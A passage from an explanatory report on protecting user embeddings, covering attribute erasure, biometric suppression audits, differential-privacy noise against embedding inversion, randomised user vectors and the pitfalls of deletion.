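The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z can omit it but must keep everything else that helps rebuild x. On BERT embeddings of biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly the level of guessing. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

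Simai and colleagues proved that if training achieved perfect reconstruction and complete independence, no classifier could recover the attribute, but real training isn't guaranteed to achieve either. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can guarantee complete erasure without damaging other information, because in the worst case an embedding could hold an attribute in a form as hard to decode as encrypted text. The best available evidence of erasure is therefore that strong classifiers fail to recover the attribute. All these methods also need examples labelled with the attribute, so a company that wants to remove information about religion from its users' embeddings must first find out the religion of some of those users.

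### Gaze, voice, typing and gait

*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, the August 2026 audit by Khan and colleagues, tested erasure on embeddings that authentication systems use to recognise people. It covered 11 models and 9 datasets of eye movements, voices, typing and touch behaviour, and walking. The researchers trained several linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict gender and reported the best result. They then applied four existing suppression methods and measured gender-prediction accuracy and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system is as likely to accept a stranger as to reject the real user.

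| Embedding | Suppression method | Gender accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, WavLM model | Adversarial | 94.8% → 57.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN model | Adversarial | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| Typing, KeyRecs data | Adversarial | 69.1% → 61.9% | 19.5% → 20.3% |
| Touch, FETA data | Adversarial | 62.0% → 50.0% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| Touch and motion, FETA data | Removing gender-related directions | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |

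Gender was predicted most accurately from voice embeddings, where it was also easiest to remove. For typing and touch embeddings, gender accuracy was only 62–69% before suppression, yet suppression often had little effect or ruined authentication. In the last row, the system recognises its users barely better than chance after suppression. In the fourth row, however, adversarial suppression lowered gender accuracy on touch data to 50% with little harm to authentication.

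Khan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the information is arranged in the embeddings. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the first encodes gender. If two people's voice embeddings differ by (1, 3), deleting the first number only reduces the distance between them from 3.2 to 3, so the system can still tell them apart. If two people's typing embeddings differ by (3, 1), the distance falls from 3.2 to 1, which makes them harder to tell apart. Typing timing and pressure may reflect both who is typing and characteristics associated with gender, in which case removing the gender information also removes some of the information that identifies the typist.

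This account is plausible, but the researchers inferred the arrangement from how well suppression worked rather than measuring it directly. The amount of data could also explain part of the contrast, since the voice dataset has 1,251 people and the typing and touch datasets have 100 to 486. The typing and touch results also leave little room for improvement. About 60% of the people in KeyRecs are men, so always guessing "man" would score about 60%. The KeyRecs accuracies are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests about 42 test cases, so the fall from 69.1% to 61.9% would be a difference of about three test cases.

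Suppression methods can also make user information easier to recover. On a gaze dataset of 96 people, a method that tries to preserve the embeddings' geometry raised the accuracy of gender prediction from 56.9% to 79.2%. A company should therefore test a method on its own embeddings before relying on it.

### Adding noise

Another approach is to add random noise to each embedding before sharing it. Differential privacy gives a way to state how much protection the noise provides. A mechanism M that randomly alters its input satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

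Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Suppose a thief thinks a message is equally likely to be about diabetes or flu. If ε = 1, seeing the noisy embedding can change those odds by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, so the thief can be at most 73% sure of either topic using any classifier, linear or not.

Protecting all possible texts equally would take so much noise that the embeddings would be of little use, so researchers often replace ε with ε × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. With ε = 10, the thief's confidence still can't exceed 73% if the embeddings are 0.1 apart. If they are 1 apart, the odds can change by a factor of 22,000, which is almost no protection.

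Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, took sentences containing sensitive words, such as names, and made copies without those words. They trained a small network to find which of an embedding's numbers best distinguished the originals from the copies, then added more noise to those numbers than to the rest. To test the defense, they tried to recover the sensitive words with Vec2Text, the method for turning embeddings back into text. They measured the embeddings' usefulness by the score on a test of judging whether two sentences have similar meanings.

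| ε | Words recovered, ordinary noise | Words recovered, targeted noise | Usefulness, ordinary noise | Usefulness, targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3% | 34.1% |

Targeting the noise helped at every setting, but the choice of ε mattered much more. Reducing recovery from 60% to 19% lowered the usefulness score by 9 points, and reducing it to 4% lowered the score by more than half. The targeted mechanism adds almost no noise to numbers it treats as harmless, so its formal guarantee is very weak for any information they contain.

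These figures measure how often words are recovered, not how accurately attributes are inferred. On clinical notes, targeted noise reduced the recovery of words revealing a patient's sex from 88% to 28%. Random guessing would get the sex right about half the time, so 28% can't be the accuracy of a sensible attempt to infer it. With ε = 10, noise reduced the share of sensitive words recovered by 68% for Vec2Text, but by only 44% for a simple classifier, a network that predicts which words a text contains.

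Noise protects users even less when someone can average many embeddings from the same person. If a service adds independent noise to each of 100 message embeddings, the noise in their average is a tenth as large. The user's habits may therefore remain clear even when the individual messages are unreadable. To protect the whole history, the service would have to divide its privacy budget, ε, among all the messages and add much more noise to each.

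### Drawing a new user vector each time

A fixed user vector identifies its owner even without a name attached, because every request with the same vector must come from the same person. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (Ding, Niu et al., 2025) proposed a way to avoid this for services such as phone keyboards, which may upload text without user IDs. Each phone learns a private probability distribution from its owner's data. For every upload, it draws a new user vector from this distribution and sends it with the text.

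One version of the method uses distributions that the server can't separate once they are mixed. Suppose each vector is a single number between 0 and 1. One user draws numbers with density 2x, which favours high values, and another with density 2(1 − x), which favours low ones. If both send equally many numbers, the combined density is ½ × 2x + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1. This is the same as if both users had drawn uniformly, so the server can't work out their individual distributions from the mixture.

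This is weaker than making each upload anonymous, because a server that learned the two distributions in some other way would know that the value 0.9 is nine times as likely to come from the first user. Ding and colleagues' other version instead keeps users' distributions close together, so that the server will usually attribute a vector to the wrong person.

The method improved accuracy by up to 5.69% over a model without personalisation and added at most 0.01 seconds to each request. But it protects only the vector, and the phone still uploads the user's text, which may reveal the writer through style or topic.

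### When personalisation needs the information

Ding and colleagues' method also shows a limit on every form of removal. If all users' vectors had the same distribution, the server could learn nothing about who sent a vector, but the vector would also be useless for personalisation, because it can only improve predictions for a particular person if it contains some information about them.

The same is true of a single attribute. If age is the only thing about a user that matters for an answer, a vector with no information about age can't improve the answer. Removing information that a model needs can make its predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random dimensions made no difference.

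Removal works best when the attribute has little to do with the task, as with gender in the test on professions. A film service could erase information about income from its users' embeddings and probably still make good recommendations. But it can't use linear erasure to hide which user a learned vector belongs to. That would require every user to have the same average vector, and since each user has only one vector, all the vectors would become identical.

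### Storing less, restricting access and deleting

Erasing attributes from an embedding one at a time leaves the others readable, but deleting the embedding removes them all. A service that uses embeddings only to filter spam could delete each one after use. Deletion is harder for search because the service would have to recompute the embeddings for every query.

Keeping only the last month of a regular user's embeddings might offer little protection against re-identification, because 16 Reddit comments were usually enough to narrow tens of thousands of candidates down to eight. Deleting older embeddings would still limit how many messages a thief could reconstruct.

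Access controls keep the vectors fully useful. A search service can return matching messages without revealing their embeddings, and a company can limit which employees may run classifiers on them. He et al. recommend access restrictions and data-use agreements when nonlinear classifiers are a concern, because linear erasure doesn't stop them. But these controls don't prevent the company from profiling its own users, and they stop working once someone steals the data. They also don't stop outsiders from inferring a user's attributes from an assistant's choices.

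Deletion has to cover everything computed from the data, as the FTC required for Everalbum's face embeddings. This takes some care with pooled embeddings. If u is the average of n message embeddings and the user deletes a message with embedding x, the service must replace u with

u′ = (n u − x) / (n − 1)

If a backup still contains u, the old average of n message embeddings, anyone who also has the new average u′ can calculate the deleted message's embedding exactly, as x = n u − (n − 1) u′. They might then recover its words with Vec2Text.

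Deleting a user's learned vector is easy, but that person's data also shaped the rest of the model. Someone with the model and a few of the person's other texts or programs could fit a new vector, as Ross and colleagues did for new students.
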